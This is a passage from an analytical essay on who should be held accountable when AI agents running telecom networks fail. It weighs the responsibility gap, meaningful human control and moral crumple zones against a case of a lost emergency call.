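Independent researchers found more mixed results. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Some thought managers now made decisions more carefully and documented them better. Others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks to protect themselves. By January 2023 Hickman knew of only one penalty, against the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures. Most of this evidence is about what people in the industry believe, so it supports the claim that managers pay more attention and keep better records, but not that banks fail less often.

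Defensive behaviour could be dangerous in a network, because a manager who feared a personal fine might add approval steps that delay repairs after a storm. The regime is also costly to run. In April 2026 the UK regulators simplified some of its rules, and the FCA says the Treasury supports a further phase that would greatly reduce the number of roles needing advance approval. Australia has a similar regime for financial firms, but it does not cover telecoms operators such as Optus.

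### The responsibility gap

All three proposals assume that someone could have prevented the failure. Matthias argues that this may be false for machines that learn. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict what it will do. If nobody had enough control, holding anyone responsible would be unjust. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

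Matthias describes a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. Because the system learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. An energy-saving agent could similarly learn over several months that nobody complains when it switches off quiet cells, and then switch off one that a caller needs.

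Putting a person in charge of every decision would not solve the problem. Matthias considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. If a specialist were available to check each result, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, an operator gains little from an agent if an engineer has to study every action it takes.

Matthias's argument is weaker for network agents for two reasons. First, many of them run on a model that stays fixed between updates, so engineers can test it, though not in every situation. Second, and more importantly, people can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the particular event. Anyone could have known that an agent that switches off cells might one day switch off one that callers need, even if nobody knew which cell or when. Matthias replies that knowing a machine's error rate does not help decide who is responsible for an error. But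 people expect drug companies to give warnings and monitor results when they know a medicine will harm a few patients, even if they don't know which ones.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the gap through design. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely. A person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little, so being in the loop is not enough. A person does not have to approve each action, but the whole system, including its users and designers, has to meet two conditions.

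The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the reasons that matter to people. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. Similarly, an energy-saving agent might leave emergency cells on for a year only because they were usually busy, then switch one off on the first quiet night. To detect this flaw, testers would have to show the agent an emergency cell with no traffic.

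The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the supplier's programmers know that the agent ignores emergency coverage but assume that the operator will check it. The operator's manager accepts responsibility for the agent but believes that it checks emergency coverage itself. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody acts. Training the manager could close this gap before a call fails.

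The account is more useful for preventing failures than for resolving liability for them afterwards. If nobody met the tracing condition, investigators can conclude that the system was not under meaningful human control, but this does not determine who should compensate the caller. The account also does not specify how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, so an agent that protected emergency cells 99% of the time might pass or fail depending on who set the standard.

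### Is it wrong to deploy an unpredictable agent?

Another reply to Matthias is that someone can be responsible because of an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who was too impaired to control the car when it crashed but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, an operator that puts an unpredictable agent in charge of emergency coverage has made a blameworthy choice, whatever the agent does later.

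The argument is convincing if the operator had a safer option. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without learning machines, but an operator can save electricity and still use a fixed rule to protect the last emergency cell in an area.

The case for blaming the operator is weaker if the agent makes callers safer overall. Suppose 12 emergency calls a year fail because engineers repair faults too slowly. With an agent, only five fail, four because of slow repairs and one because of the agent's own unforeseen mistake. It would be odd to blame the operator for using the agent. But the caller harmed by the agent may not be one of those it helped, and still has a strong claim to compensation. The operator could owe that payment without having done anything wrong. Matthias's own example of a Mars vehicle lost through nobody's fault supports this, because society shares such losses through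 taxes and insurance.

### The engineer in the crumple zone

The person nearest to a failure often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases where this person had little control over the automated system that failed. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped warning them of a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. American news reports focused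 on the pilots, although the official report had also identified problems with training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not on this aircraft.

Elish is concerned that the rules count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, even if people are bad at taking over suddenly. The pilot then appears responsible for any remaining failure. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes.

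Staff do not always get the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Slow, careful inquiries may protect staff better than immediate explanations. However, much of Elish's evidence concerns press coverage, which does not show how often courts or employers wrongly punish individuals.

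Medsker and Virmani argue that requiring human approval can create a crumple zone, because it gives a company someone to blame. They say approval is real only if the person has enough information and time, and the system enforces a refusal. They see a crumple zone in Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as "user error", though it is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. An engineer who had enough information and time and approved it anyway would deserve some of the blame.

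### One lost call, five causes

The emergency cell could have gone off for several reasons, and the proposals often disagree about who should answer.

Suppose first that the operator's coverage map wrongly showed a second emergency cell in the area. Under all three proposals, the operator or one of its staff would be responsible. If responsibility depends on control, the supplier may share it, as in the example of cell 117.

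The disagreement is sharper if the supplier changed the model overnight without notice and the new version stopped checking for emergency coverage. Under the first proposal, the operator would be accountable even though it had no chance to test the change. Under the second, the supplier would be accountable. Under the third, accountability would depend on what the responsible manager had done beforehand. The manager probably took reasonable steps if they had demanded notice of updates and the supplier broke its promise to give it, but probably did not if they had never asked about updates.

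A manager might instead have set the agent's confidence threshold too low. Suppose engineers recommended that the agent switch off a cell only if it estimated at least a 99% chance that another cell covered the area, but a manager chose 80% to save more electricity. If the agent's estimates were accurate, one in five cells that it switched off at exactly 80% confidence would leave a gap in coverage. The manager controlled the threshold and should answer for that choice. But a regime for senior managers might cover only the manager's boss, who would answer for poor supervision.

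In another version of the case, an engineer approved the action after six seconds. If 60 other proposals were waiting and this one did not mention emergency coverage, the engineer was in a crumple zone, left to take the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent, and whoever set the workload should answer for it. An engineer who had ten minutes, a clear warning and the power to refuse would bear much more of the responsibility.

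Finally, agents from two suppliers might have conflicted. One lowered a neighbouring cell's power because the emergency cell was on. Moments later, the other switched off the emergency cell because its last reading showed that the neighbour covered the area. Each decision was reasonable given the information that agent had. Each supplier could have made its agent check again before acting, but only the operator could require both agents to use the same up-to-date record.

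| Cause | If the operator always answers | If responsibility follows control | If a senior manager answers | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Operator | Operator; perhaps the supplier too | Manager for network data, if upkeep was poor | Whether the supplier shares responsibility |
| Silent model update | Operator | Supplier | Manager for suppliers, if checks were poor | Whether the operator answers for a change it could not see |
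| Low threshold | Operator | The manager who set it | That manager if senior; otherwise their boss, if supervision was poor | Whether the company or a person answers |
| Approval in seconds | Operator | Whoever set the workload; the engineer only if approval was real | Manager for network operations, if staffing was poor | Whether the engineer had real control |
| Conflicting agents | Operator | Operator and both suppliers, in disputed shares | Manager for how agents interact, if the operator named one | How to divide the blame, and whether anyone had the task |

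If investigators ruled out all five causes and found a well-tested agent, careful managers and a mistake that nobody could have predicted in detail, only the first proposal would reliably give the caller someone to hold accountable. Nobody would have had enough control to be accountable under the second, and a manager who took reasonable steps would not be accountable under the third. A responsibility gap is most plausible in cases like this, which are far fewer than all the failures that involve an AI agent.

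### What each proposal needs

Each proposal would fail without preparation, and most of that work has to happen before an agent touches the live network.

| Proposal | Contracts | Staffing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator always answers | A right to recover losses from suppliers, with a cap high enough to matter | Staff who can test, restrict and stop every agent | Failed calls, and the operator's decisions about each agent's powers |
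| Responsibility follows control | Notice of every model change; a list of who controls each setting; access to suppliers' logs | People at both companies who can test updates and investigate faults at night | The model, map and settings behind each action, and messages between agents |
| Senior manager answers | Suppliers must provide test results, not just assurances | One named manager for each agent, with a deputy and the power to suspend it | The manager's duties, the evidence they saw, and their response to warnings |

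A contract could require the supplier to give two weeks' notice of model updates and let the operator keep the old version while testing the new one. Urgent security fixes would need a shorter notice period. The operator would also have to accept a limit on how long it could delay an update, because an operator that refused one for six months would control whether any fault the update could have fixed remained in the system.

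Besides a manager for each agent, someone must be responsible for how the agents work together, with the authority to suspend either supplier's agent. Otherwise no one is assigned to resolve conflicts between two agents. TeckNexus advises operators to decide in writing who owns such joint decisions before an incident forces them to.

Engineers need protection under all three proposals. Their job descriptions could state how many approvals they must handle in an hour and let them suspend optional changes when the queue grows too long. The record of each approval should include the time taken, the size of the queue and the information on the engineer's screen. An investigator who knew only that the engineer approved the loss of emergency coverage in six seconds could easily mistake an impossible workload for carelessness.
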